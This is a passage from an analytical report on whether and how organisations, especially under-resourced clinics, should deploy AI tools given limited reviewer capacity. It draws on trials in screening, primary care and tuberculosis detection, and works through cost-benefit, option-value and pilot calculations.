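Feedback is a promising form of training. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how their first three solutions had turned out. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the rise because every participant received the feedback. The evidence for general AI courses is weaker. The physicians in Pakistan had all taken one and were still misled, but without an untrained group for comparison, we don't know how much worse they would have done without the course.

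Interface design has produced mixed results. The programmers readily identified faulty code when a failed check drew attention to it, but explanations are less dependable. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while in their 2026 analysis explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, warns that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, as the citations did in Chanda and colleagues' experiment. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that reviewers justify important decisions in their own words, which at least makes it harder to approve something without properly reviewing it.

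Asking people to approve fewer, larger items may also help. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of single permission requests, though some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger. But fewer requests do not guarantee closer attention. In Yan's experiment, one group wrote standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. When an overreaching action still needed their decision, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything case by case.

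Anthropic's results support selective review, in which software does the first check and people see only part of the output. Its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw. The check stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed, so using both would have caught 89.6%. A competent programmer would recognise these commands as dangerous, and software may do much worse on a subtly wrong reply to a patient. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

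A person can also judge the case before seeing the AI's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than those of either group alone because the two made different errors. Judging first saves little labour, since someone still has to work through every case, and the result is not always more accurate than the AI's answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which physicians improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

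### A test with planted errors

An adopter can measure its own detection rate, which none of these studies provides, by using planted errors of the kind Naito proposes for audits during a pilot. Someone who knows the work has to prepare the errors and mix them into the reviewers' normal queue.

The test result depends heavily on which errors are included. In the programming experiment, the share of hidden defects that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a test built from easy errors could make almost any organisation look safe. The best source is the errors found in local validation, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred, with extra examples of the most harmful kinds reported separately.

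Reviewers should have the same caseload, time per item and shift length during the test as they would after full deployment. A pilot with a light caseload and keen volunteers will overstate how many errors reviewers catch, and a half-hour test will miss the decline that Anthropic saw over a long session. Staff should know that some outputs contain planted errors, but not which ones. Knowing this probably makes them more alert than usual, so the result may be optimistic. A planted error must never reach a patient or a live system. In Anthropic's study, only the text of the request changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. A clinic could have its software hold back every planted reply after the nurse approves it.

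How many errors to plant depends on the precision the adopter wants. For a detection rate d and a margin of error m, the usual approximation at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × d(1−d)/m².

If the clinic expects its nurses to catch 80% of the planted errors and wants to know the rate to within 10 percentage points, it needs to plant about 62 (3.84 × 0.16/0.01).

The clinic should spread the 62 planted errors over eight weeks. The nurses have time to review 400 drafts a week, of which about eight contain a real error. If the clinic planted all 62 in one week, about one draft in six would contain an error, and the nurses would soon be on the alert. Planting eight a week would raise the share from 2% to 4%, which is less conspicuous. The table shows what the clinic would know after tests of different lengths if the nurses caught about 80% of the planted errors.

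| Planted errors | Caught | Plausible range for the true rate (95%) | Weeks at eight a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% | 2 |
| 64 | 51 | 68% to 88% | 8 |
| 250 | 200 | 75% to 84% | 32 |

A test with ten planted errors is almost useless, because the result fits both a good review process and one that misses half the errors. Sixty-four planted errors are enough for a first decision. If the clinic had time to review all 1,000 drafts, and the nurses were as careful as in the test, they would miss between about 2.5 and 6.3 of the 20 errors each week. The ranges assume that the planted errors are equally hard to catch and the nurses equally good at catching them. If one nurse misses most of them, the uncertainty is wider, and the clinic needs to address that nurse's reviewing.

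An average catch rate of 80% may not be relevant to the most dangerous errors. To be 95% confident that its nurses catch at least 95% of doubled doses, the clinic would have to plant 59 doubled doses and see the nurses catch every one, because nurses who catch exactly 95% would catch all 59 only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

The clinic should also record every override, meaning every time a nurse rejects or changes a draft, and have a doctor judge a sample of them. The doctor needs to find out how often an override corrected a real error and how often it made a sound draft worse. Counting overrides is not enough, because a low number may mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them, and a high number may come from rewording that doesn't make anyone safer. The doctor should also check a sample of the drafts that nurses approved unchanged, since it can reveal kinds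 of error that nobody thought to plant.

All of this requires someone who can tell a right output from a wrong one. The small clinic with the X-ray tool has no such person. It would have to borrow a radiologist to build the test, and its nurse manager would almost certainly fail.

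## Estimating what is lost by not deploying

The small clinic whose nurse manager cannot catch the X-ray tool's errors has a good reason to turn the tool down. It first needs to estimate the benefit it would give up, which depends on whether a skilled person, an overworked one or nobody would otherwise do the work.

Declining to deploy gives up more benefit when the alternative is worse. Suppose the tool finds 80 of every 100 serious problems on the clinic's films. If a radiologist already finds 75, the tool adds about five. If nobody reads the films, the same tool could add 80, provided someone acts on its findings.

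### Where skilled people already do the work

Some of the strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening in Sweden, where screening without AI is already very good because two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports that screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

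The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed clear. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to test whether AI support was appreciably worse on this measure, and the result shows that it was not.

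How much benefit is lost by not deploying depends on which outcome an adopter counts. In two groups of about 53,000 women each, screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Of the other 65 extra cancers detected, some would presumably have surfaced later, and some might never have caused harm. A screening service that declined the system would give up about 1.4 extra detections per 1,000 women, but perhaps only 0.2 prevented interval cancers.

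It would also give up the time AI could save radiologists. AI support cut screen-reading work by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. For 10,000 women, that would reduce 20,000 readings to about 11,200. Where patients wait weeks for a scan result because radiologists are busy, the time saved may matter more than the extra detections.

The Swedish trial's result cannot carry over to a clinic with no radiologist, because at least one moderately to highly experienced radiologist read every mammogram there. The trial also used one type of mammography machine and one AI system, which its developers had trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants continuous monitoring wherever screening programmes adopt such tools.

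For a service with only one radiologist per mammogram, a South Korean study of single reading is a closer comparison. Radiologists in that study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. In another trial, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists, but radiologists also read the same mammograms, so no woman depended on the software alone.

### Where the staff are stretched

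Patients in poorer countries often get inadequate care rather than none. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) cites an estimate that 60% of people who die from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries had already reached the health system. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, provide much of Kenya's primary care. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of them AI Consult, a tool that checks the patient's record during the visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

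*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 patient visits to clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians, who rated a sample of the records without knowing which group each came from, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Across the 400,000 visits Penda's clinics receive each year, that would mean about 22,000 fewer visits with a diagnostic error. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and helped write the paper. The physicians agreed only modestly on which visits contained an error, and patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better.

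Penda worked hard to get this result. It had used electronic records since 2017 and had audited an earlier version of the tool on 100 cases. Even so, the new version cut treatment errors by only 4.3% in its first month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Visits by clinicians who could see the tool's red alerts ended with one unresolved almost as often as visits by colleagues who could not. Penda then rewrote the software so that it answered in under three seconds on average, appointed an experienced user at each clinic to help the others, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. Over the next seven weeks, treatment errors were reduced by 12.7%. The clinicians had also had more practice by then, and the plausible ranges for the two periods overlap, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

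Agweyu and colleagues later ran a randomised trial at Penda with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered an adverse event. This happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. But after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool did improve notes, treatment plans and recorded diagnoses. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

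The trial also shows that clinicians did not follow much of the good advice they received. Expert physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in 28% of cases.

Neither study included a clinic without Penda's resources, so it is hard to say whether one would gain more or less from the tool. Penda already had regular audits, peer review and feedback, and Agweyu and colleagues suspect that this left the tool less to improve. A clinic with weaker care has more errors to prevent, but it may also have nobody to fix slow software or notice that staff are ignoring the alerts. Penda's first month suggests that the tool does little in those conditions.

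### Where specialists are scarce

The closest example to the small clinic's choice is software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, ran such software on old X-rays of 93,319 patients from 39 county and township facilities in China. Laboratory tests had confirmed tuberculosis in 273 of these patients. The software flagged 229 of the 273 (83.9%), while the radiologists' original reports had mentioned tuberculosis in 70 (25.6%).

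The gap of 159 patients overstates what the facilities lost by not having the software. All 273 patients received a confirmed diagnosis within six months of the X-ray, so for them the loss was a delay in diagnosis. But the count leaves out anyone whose tuberculosis was never confirmed. The benefit also depends on what happens after the software flags an X-ray. If radiologists reviewed only the flagged films and trusted their own judgement as before, they might still find only the original 70.

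The software flagged 13,515 people, or 59 for every confirmed case, so following up every flag would take a lot of work. A facility that could not test so many people could follow up only those with scores above 0.75. This smaller group has 4,618 people, or 24 per confirmed case, and still includes 189 of the 273 confirmed cases. A small facility can therefore keep much of the benefit with about a third of the follow-up.

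A laboratory test can take over part of the checking. Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology*, screened 20,023 adults in Lesotho and South Africa. People whose X-rays the software scored above a threshold gave a sputum sample for a rapid molecular test, so the screening did not depend on a radiologist. This approach and a second one, which added a blood test, detected 73 cases between them, of which the first found 69. The sputum test corrects the software's false alarms but not its missed cases, because people who score below the threshold don't take it.

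The sites in Lesotho and South Africa still needed technical help. Scores varied so much with the X-ray equipment that the researchers had to reset the thresholds early in the trial, using data from earlier surveys with similar machines. A district hospital without such data or a statistician might send too many people for testing or miss too many cases.

The trial had no group without the software, so it does not directly show what would be lost by not using it. The researchers calculated that giving everyone the sputum test instead would cost $6,961 per case found, compared with $5,454 with the software, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. A programme that could afford to test everyone would spend more per case without the software, but it would find more cases.

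The best of these studies for comparison with ordinary care is an older trial at a clinic in Malawi that had nurses and clinical officers but no physicians. In *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough*, MacPherson, Webb and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some patients to usual care and others to HIV testing plus an X-ray read by software. Within 56 days, 15 of the 497 patients in the screening group had started tuberculosis treatment, compared with 5 of the 473 in usual care. The median wait for treatment was one day in the screening group and eleven days in usual care.

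These numbers are small, and the software was only part of the package. The study brought its own radiographers, and a consultant radiologist read every X-ray remotely and had patients with abnormal findings called back. The clinic would ordinarily have had neither. At day 56, two people in each group still had undiagnosed tuberculosis. The researchers estimated that the full package had zero chance of being cost-effective over that short period, even at a threshold of $1,200 per year of healthy life gained.

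Training seems to matter here as much as at Penda. In district facilities in Viet Nam, Innes, Martinez and colleagues found that physicians agreed with the software on 47% of X-rays suggestive of tuberculosis after three months and 76% after nine. Confirmed cases rose from 858 to 2,112 per 100,000 X-rays over the same period. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of this rise came from training.

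### The cost of waiting for a better system

The best-known argument that waiting can kill people comes from road safety. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND simulated US road deaths under many assumptions about automated cars. They compared allowing the cars on the road when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and hundreds of thousands more in some.

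When RAND published this, nobody had a long record of driverless travel to test it against. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has since analysed more than 270 million driverless miles. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the figure depends on which human drivers count as comparable. If it is roughly right, keeping these cars off the road allows many injury crashes that could have been prevented.

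This benefit comes from Waymo's whole operation. The company develops the driving software and runs the service, and its engineers can investigate a crash and change the code. A bus company that bought an automated vehicle without that support could not assume the vehicle would have the same safety record.

RAND's argument also assumes the car is already safer than the average driver. An adopter that cannot test a system does not know whether the system has reached that point. Waiting to find out is different from waiting for near-perfection, and may take much less time.

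### When the gain is small or unproven

Adopters should not assume a benefit exists. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* selected 275 publications from the past decade and found that good results on old data often came without evidence of better care. Only 13 included measures of workflow or process, and only four were formal economic evaluations.

Documentation tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, are commonly bought and plausibly useful. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, 2026) reports a three-month pilot at McLeod Health, a non-academic group of seven hospitals in the Carolinas. Time spent on notes fell by 28%, saving each clinician 3.6 hours a month. Work on records outside office hours fell by 35%, though this drop could be due to chance.

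The figures come from favourable conditions. McLeod chose physicians who were among the most efficient 30% at documentation. The analysis left out clinicians who rarely used the tool, so it covers only 23 of the 49 who started, and it had no control group. McLeod had also prepared far more thoroughly than a small practice could. It staged 15 scripted consultations to compare vendors, had 25 people rank the resulting notes without knowing which vendor had produced them, and had its informatics and security staff examine the finalists.

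In a small practice, oversight could use up most of the time the tool saves. Two doctors who each saved 3.6 hours a month would gain about 86 hours a year. Lu and colleagues estimated that a repeat of their audit at Stanford would take about 75 hours. That audit covered models that predict death, and a note-taking tool may need a lighter one. But the practice would also have to choose the tool, train its staff and deal with faults. A hospital group can spread that work over hundreds of doctors.

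McLeod's projected revenue gain of $2,629 per clinician per month should be read with similar care. Only $379 came from billing for more complex visits. The rest came from an 8.5% rise in visits by established patients, which Frost acknowledges could be partly seasonal. Higher billing also costs whoever pays the bill, so an adopter should not count it as a benefit to patients.

### Making the estimate

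An adopter can estimate its forgone benefit in four steps.

1. Name the alternative. Write down who would do the work without the system, how long people would wait and how often things would go wrong.
2. Take the effect from the nearest comparable study, preferably one that measured what happened to people and compared the system with a similar alternative.
3. Discount the effect for any staff, training or technical support that the study site had and the adopter lacks.
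4. State who loses if the adopter does not use the system, and what they lose.

One closely matched study can give a better estimate of what is lost by not deploying than an average across studies. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools three breast-screening trials but advises against using the result, because the trials asked different questions. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* also stresses that the gains depend on the tool and how it fits into the screening process. A small organisation may struggle to find a close match, because the published experience probably comes mostly from better-supported sites. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* reports that in 2024, 86% of US hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of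 independent hospitals.

The first three steps fit into a simple formula:

forgone benefit = N × r × e × k

Here N is the number of cases a year, r is the share that go badly without the system, e is the share of those bad outcomes that the system prevented in the study, and k is the share of that effect the adopter expects to keep without the study's support.

A hypothetical primary care clinic with 10,000 visits a year is considering a tool like Penda's. It has no audits and nobody to coach staff, and 6% of its treatments fail, three times the rate at Penda. The nearest study is the randomised trial, where the best estimate was a reduction in treatment failures of about 23%. The clinic could set k to 1/3, because the fall in treatment errors in Penda's first month was about a third of what it later became. The tool would then prevent an estimated 10,000 × 0.06 × 0.23 × 1/3, or 46, treatment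 failures a year.

A clinic with Penda's 2% failure rate and all of its support would also give up 46 (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.23). In this example, the worse alternative and the missing support cancel out. With other numbers, either could have the larger effect, so "we have the greatest need" and "we have the least support" are both incomplete arguments.

The estimate of 46 is very uncertain. At the favourable end of the trial's range, the tool would prevent about 90 failures. At the other end, it would cause about 48 extra failures. That second figure is not discounted, because a lack of support gives no reason to expect less harm. The value of k is also little better than a guess. It comes from physicians' ratings of errors, not from treatment failures, and even in its first month Penda had far better technical support than this clinic. If staff ignored every alert, k would be zero.

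The clinic also has to avoid counting harm twice. The trial counted all treatment failures, including any caused by the tool's bad advice, so its result already accounts for such harm under Penda's supervision. In weighing benefit against harm, the clinic should add only the further harm that its own weaker supervision would allow.

The last step, identifying who bears the loss, can change the decision even when the estimated loss stays the same. If the clinic declines the tool, the loss falls on patients whose treatment fails, most of whom will never know that a tool might have helped. If McLeod had declined its documentation tool, clinicians would have lost some free evenings and the hospital some income. Patients might also have lost something, since their satisfaction scores rose after the pilot, but without a control group nobody can tell how much of that rise came from the tool.

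## Choosing between full use, limited use, a pilot, waiting and declining

An adopter that has estimated the benefit, the errors and the reviewer hours can compare its options with one sum:

net value = benefit − harm from undetected errors − cost of review − fixed cost of oversight

The benefit of a system is the improvement over what would happen without it, so declining has a net value of zero. The benefit includes avoiding the mistakes that staff would have made doing the work themselves. The fixed cost covers monitoring, audits and other work that hardly depends on the number of outputs. The adopter should choose the option with the highest net value among those it has the staff for, and decline if they are all negative.

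### The clinic's decision

The clinic with AI-drafted replies gets 1,000 messages a week and has 20 nurse hours, enough to check 400 replies. Suppose each AI reply is worth $6 more than what the patient gets now, each undetected error does $400 of harm, a nurse hour costs $60, and the fixed cost is $700 a week. As before, 2% of drafts contain an error that matters, and nurses catch 80% of the errors in the drafts they check.

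| Option | Nurse hours | Undetected errors | Weekly net value at $6 a reply | Weekly net value at $9 a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 replies, all checked | 50 | 4 | +$700 | +$3,700 |
| 1,000 replies, 400 checked | 20 | 13.6 | −$1,340 | +$1,660 |
| 400 replies, all checked | 20 | 1.6 | −$140 | +$1,060 |
| Declining | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

If each reply brings $6 of benefit, checking every reply would produce $6,000 of benefit against $1,600 of harm, $3,000 of nurse time and the $700 fixed cost, for a net gain of $700. But the clinic doesn't have the 50 nurse hours this would take, and both options it can staff have a negative value, so it should decline.

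A little more nurse time could change the clinic's decision. Each checked reply adds $1.40, which is the $6 benefit minus $3 for the nurse's time and $1.60 for the errors nurses miss. The clinic therefore needs 500 checked replies a week, or 25 nurse hours, to cover the fixed cost. It could sensibly reopen the decision if it found more than five extra nurse hours a week. If a check took longer than 4.4 minutes instead of 3, extra hours would not help, because each checked reply would cost more than it was worth.

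Now suppose nobody would otherwise answer these messages, and this raises the benefit to $9 a reply. An unchecked reply, which lost $2 before, now adds $1. Even the deployment with too few reviewers is worth $1,660 a week, and limited deployment is worth $1,060, so declining would be a mistake. The coverage ratio is still 40% and the nurses are no better at finding errors, so the values have changed only because the messages would otherwise go unanswered.

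The result is just as sensitive to the harm figure. At $6 a reply and $300 of harm per error, both options the clinic can staff are worth $20 a week. Few clinics know the average harm of an error that precisely, so this one should repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest figures it finds plausible.

### Choosing which outputs to check

The table assumes that the nurses who check 400 of 1,000 replies pick them at random. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a condition for when checking a single output is worth the cost:

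q < 1 − r − c/H

Here q is the probability that the output is right, r the probability that an error remains after review, c the cost of the review and H the harm from an error. For the clinic's average draft, q is 0.98, which is below the right-hand side of 1 − 0.004 − 3/400, or 0.9885, so checking is worth its cost. It stops being worth it when the chance of an error falls below about 0.94%, because a check that catches 80% of $400 errors then saves less, on average, than the $3 it costs.

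If nurses can recognise the riskier drafts, and the 400 they check contain 16 of the 20 errors, using the tool for all 1,000 replies is worth $1,220 a week even at $6 a reply. That is more than the clinic would gain by checking everything. Using the tool for all replies breaks even when the 400 contain a little over 12 of the errors, so at $6 a reply the clinic should decline only if it cannot sort the drafts that well.

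Whether an adopter can tell which outputs need checking depends partly on the product. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI tools on six kinds of financial document work. Reviewers had to check all the output of a plain tool that stated no confidence, because they had no basis for skipping any of it. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share they had to check fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 cases. Adding a step in which the tool checked its own work lowered the share only to 44%, with errors within the limit in 16 of 20 cases, and more than doubled the running time compared with the plain tool.

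Sorting cases well between an AI agent and human reviewers cannot make up for weak reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues repeated their analysis of AI agents assuming that clinicians correctly resolve 80% of the cases they review, instead of 90%. Under that assumption, 311 of the 496 policies for dividing work between agent and clinician sent every case to the clinician, which amounts to not deploying the agent.

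### What averages conceal

A system can have a positive total value and still harm one group of people. Suppose that 100 of the clinic's 1,000 messages come from patients writing in a second language, and that the tool gets 11% of its replies to them wrong, compared with 1% of its other replies. The overall error rate is 2%. At a benefit of $9 per reply, an unchecked reply is worth +$1 on average, but +$5 for the larger group and −$35 for the smaller one. Even after a nurse's check, a reply to someone in the smaller group is worth −$2.80. The clinic would do better to have nurses answer those 100 messages themselves.

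Very different risks can have the same average harm of $400. Every error might do about $400 of harm, or one error in 1,000 might do $400,000 of harm and the rest none. In the second case, a clinic that used the tool for 1,000 replies and checked 400 at random would let through a $400,000 error about every 17 months. A pilot of a few weeks would almost certainly not reveal the problem. A clinic can reasonably refuse such a risk even when the sum is positive, or keep the tool away from messages that could lead to such an error, such as questions about doses.

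Vendors' accuracy figures can mislead in a related way. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models AI that is excellent at some tasks and unreliable at others that look similar. Gans compares it to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the longer spans are the dangerous ones. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long spans and so experiences an average of 6.8 metres. Similarly, a test that weights every type of task equally will understate the error rate for an adopter whose work falls mostly where the tool is weak. Gans also shows that people who know where a tool is reliable can gain from using it there, even when using it everywhere would do more harm than good, which is why sorting the drafts helps the clinic.

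### Waiting and the value of keeping a choice open

Waiting, like declining, leaves things as they are for now, but an organisation that waits may learn something that improves its later decision. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value". *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced a version of the idea for choices such as whether to build on a piece of land, where building is permanent and its future costs are unknown.

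Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as

option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

where B₀ and B₁ are the future benefits of leaving the land alone and of building, and E means the expected value. The first term is what the decision-maker can expect by learning the benefits and then choosing. The second is what they can expect by choosing now on the basis of averages. The difference is never negative. Fisher shows that it is formally the same as the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later described for business investment.

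*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now has an expected value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the firm gives up the first year's sales. But if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once.

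For an adopter, the permanent loss may be money, such as the cost of rebuilding its records system around one product, or irreversible harm to a patient. Waiting saves the clinic little money if it can cancel its message tool at a month's notice, but it has more reason to wait if it would have to let go of the staff who now answer messages before adopting the tool.

Fisher stresses that waiting has option value only if the adopter learns something by waiting. A clinic that puts off its decision for a year without arranging to measure anything will probably be no better informed at the end. It will also have gone without the AI's benefits in the meantime, and the harm from a late diagnosis can be as irreversible as the harm from a wrong one.

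In *Health Technologies and Impermissible Delays*, Rosenqvist, Dustler and Brännmark (2025) argue that delays in adopting health technologies can be morally wrong. They hold that a health service must adopt a technology if its expected effect on patients is better than that of current care and the reasons against it are not strong enough. Their example is a form of mammography that takes X-ray images from several angles and finds more tumours, though it is not proven that finding them benefits patients. Some clinics already own the equipment but don't use it this way. A shortage of reviewers is often a stronger objection than any these clinics face. But by their argument, an organisation that delays for this reason must still show that using the system with too few reviewers would do more harm than good.

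### When a pilot is better than waiting

*Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes an older model by McCardle in which technology adoption depends on two thresholds. The decision-maker adopts the technology if its expected benefit is above the upper threshold, rejects it if the benefit is below the lower one, and pays for more information if the benefit is in between. An organisation in that middle range has to decide whether a pilot is worth its cost.

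Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models the choice between deploying now, running a pilot and waiting. A firm that uses AI earns A × k × m, where A is the economic importance of the task, k the firm's own ability to use AI well and m the quality of the AI available. Deployment costs I, which the firm cannot recover. The future quality of AI, M, is uncertain. A firm that waits sees M before it decides, so the value of waiting is

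W = δ × E[max(AkM − I, 0)]

where δ discounts later gains. A pilot costs c and raises the firm's ability by ℓ, so its value is

P = δ × E[max(A(k + ℓ)M − I, 0)] − c

The pilot is better than waiting only if c is less than the expected gain from what the firm learns. A polished demonstration that teaches the firm nothing it can use later has an ℓ of about zero, so it is not worth paying for.

A firm that deploys now earns immediately and learns from using the system, but it captures only a share of later progress if the system is hard to upgrade. In one of Tewari's illustrations, a firm that would capture 20% of later progress does best with a pilot, worth 0.117 in arbitrary units, compared with 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for deploying. If the firm could capture 80%, deploying would be the best choice, worth 0.358. Rapid progress in AI can therefore be a reason to postpone full deployment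 while learning as much as possible.

Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI companies, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the value of those investments. The condition for a pilot is still sound, but the model leaves out the risks that matter most to an under-resourced adopter. In the model, AI always produces a positive surplus before costs, so it never harms anyone, and the firm can lose no more than c on a failed pilot. Tewari also assumes that the firm knows in advance how much it will learn.

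The clinic can include harm when it applies the condition. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that its nurses can recognise the riskier drafts. At $6 a reply, deploying for all 1,000 messages would then be worth either +$1,220 or −$1,340 a week, an average of −$60, so the clinic should not do so straight away. It could instead run a pilot on 400 messages a week for eight weeks, with nurses marking each draft as risky or safe before checking it. The pilot would cost 8 × $140, or $1,120, including the harm from about 13 undetected errors. The clinic would then deploy only if the marking had worked. An even chance of gaining $1,220 a week is worth an average of $610 a week, which would cover the cost of the pilot in less than two weeks.

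The clinic could also run the test on drafts that it never sends. This would cost about $9,600 in nurse time, because the replies would go unused, but no patient would receive a wrong one. In this example even the more expensive test would pay for itself within 16 weeks, so the clinic has little excuse for exposing patients to an untested tool.

Health agencies face a similar choice when the evidence for a treatment is incomplete. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* distinguishes "approval with research", in which patients get a treatment while researchers collect more data, from "only in research", in which the agency postpones its decision until the data are in. "Only in research" suits treatments that have large, unrecoverable costs or would be hard to withdraw. An organisation considering AI can use the same test to choose between limited deployment with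 close monitoring and a pilot with a fixed end.

A pilot also has to test what will matter in regular use. Ahuja compared 72 combinations of task, AI model and tool design. Of these, 57 passed a demonstration, meaning one correct run on one case, but only 32 met a stricter standard for regular use. That standard required 99% accuracy, the same answer to the same input, real citations and useful confidence levels. One model seemed able to spot accounts that did not balance, but it was close to guessing and usually got the size of the discrepancy wrong. The standard reflects one practitioner's judgement, but two of its tests are easy enough to include in almost any pilot: running the same case three times and checking that the cited passages exist.

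Tewari recommends that a firm state in advance which results would lead it to deploy the system and which would end the pilot. Without such a rule, the clinic might keep running a pilot that loses $140 a week because nobody has a reason to stop.

### Errors that people blame on the AI

Better results for patients may not be enough to make deployment worthwhile for the organisation that decides. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) begins with Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. In September 2023 a report found that Cruise's cars in San Francisco had far fewer crashes than human-driven taxis. About a week later, another car knocked a pedestrian into a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged the person about 20 feet while pulling over. California withdrew the company's licence, and GM later gave up on driverless taxis. The accident was consistent with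 the safety figures, but a human driver would not have made that mistake.

Lehner and Yeo use the term "counterfactual miss" for a bad outcome that would not have happened without the AI. In their invented example of cancer screening, 200 of 1,000 patients have cancer. Clinicians find 145 of these cancers alone and 160 with AI. With the AI, they find 25 cancers they would otherwise have missed, but miss 10 they would otherwise have found. Missed cancers lead to investigations, so people discover 80% of the misses caused by the AI but only 1% of its successes. When people discover a miss, they accuse the clinic of deferring to a machine and may sue.

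When Lehner and Yeo count only patient outcomes and their ordinary costs, AI raises the value to the clinic from 0.18 to 0.40 per case. When they add the consequences of blame and credit, the value with AI falls to 0.152, slightly worse than not using AI. Nearly all of the fall comes from the ten cancers missed because of the AI. This doesn't prove anything about real clinics, but it shows how a few visible errors can outweigh a larger number of unnoticed successes.

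A clinic that declined for this reason would mainly be protecting itself. For every 1,000 people screened, 15 fewer cancers would be found and there would be 20 more false alarms. The public has some interest in avoiding a backlash, because a backlash can end a service that prevents more harm than it causes, as may have happened with Cruise. But an adopter should calculate the net benefit separately for the people it serves and for itself. If the result is negative only for itself, its problem is liability or reputation, and it should not present the decision to decline as a safety measure.

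Changing how people use the system may solve that problem. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, clinicians accepted the AI's confident findings of cancer and read every other scan without its help. This removed almost all of the burden of blame and kept much of the benefit to patients. When clinicians also read the AI's explanations for the uncertain cases, patients did better still, but the burden of blame returned because clinicians sometimes believed wrong explanations. Having clinicians read every scan first and consult the AI only when unsure also worked well. But it adds to their workload, so it is a poor solution for a clinic already short of readers.

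### Whether it is enough to make fewer errors than people

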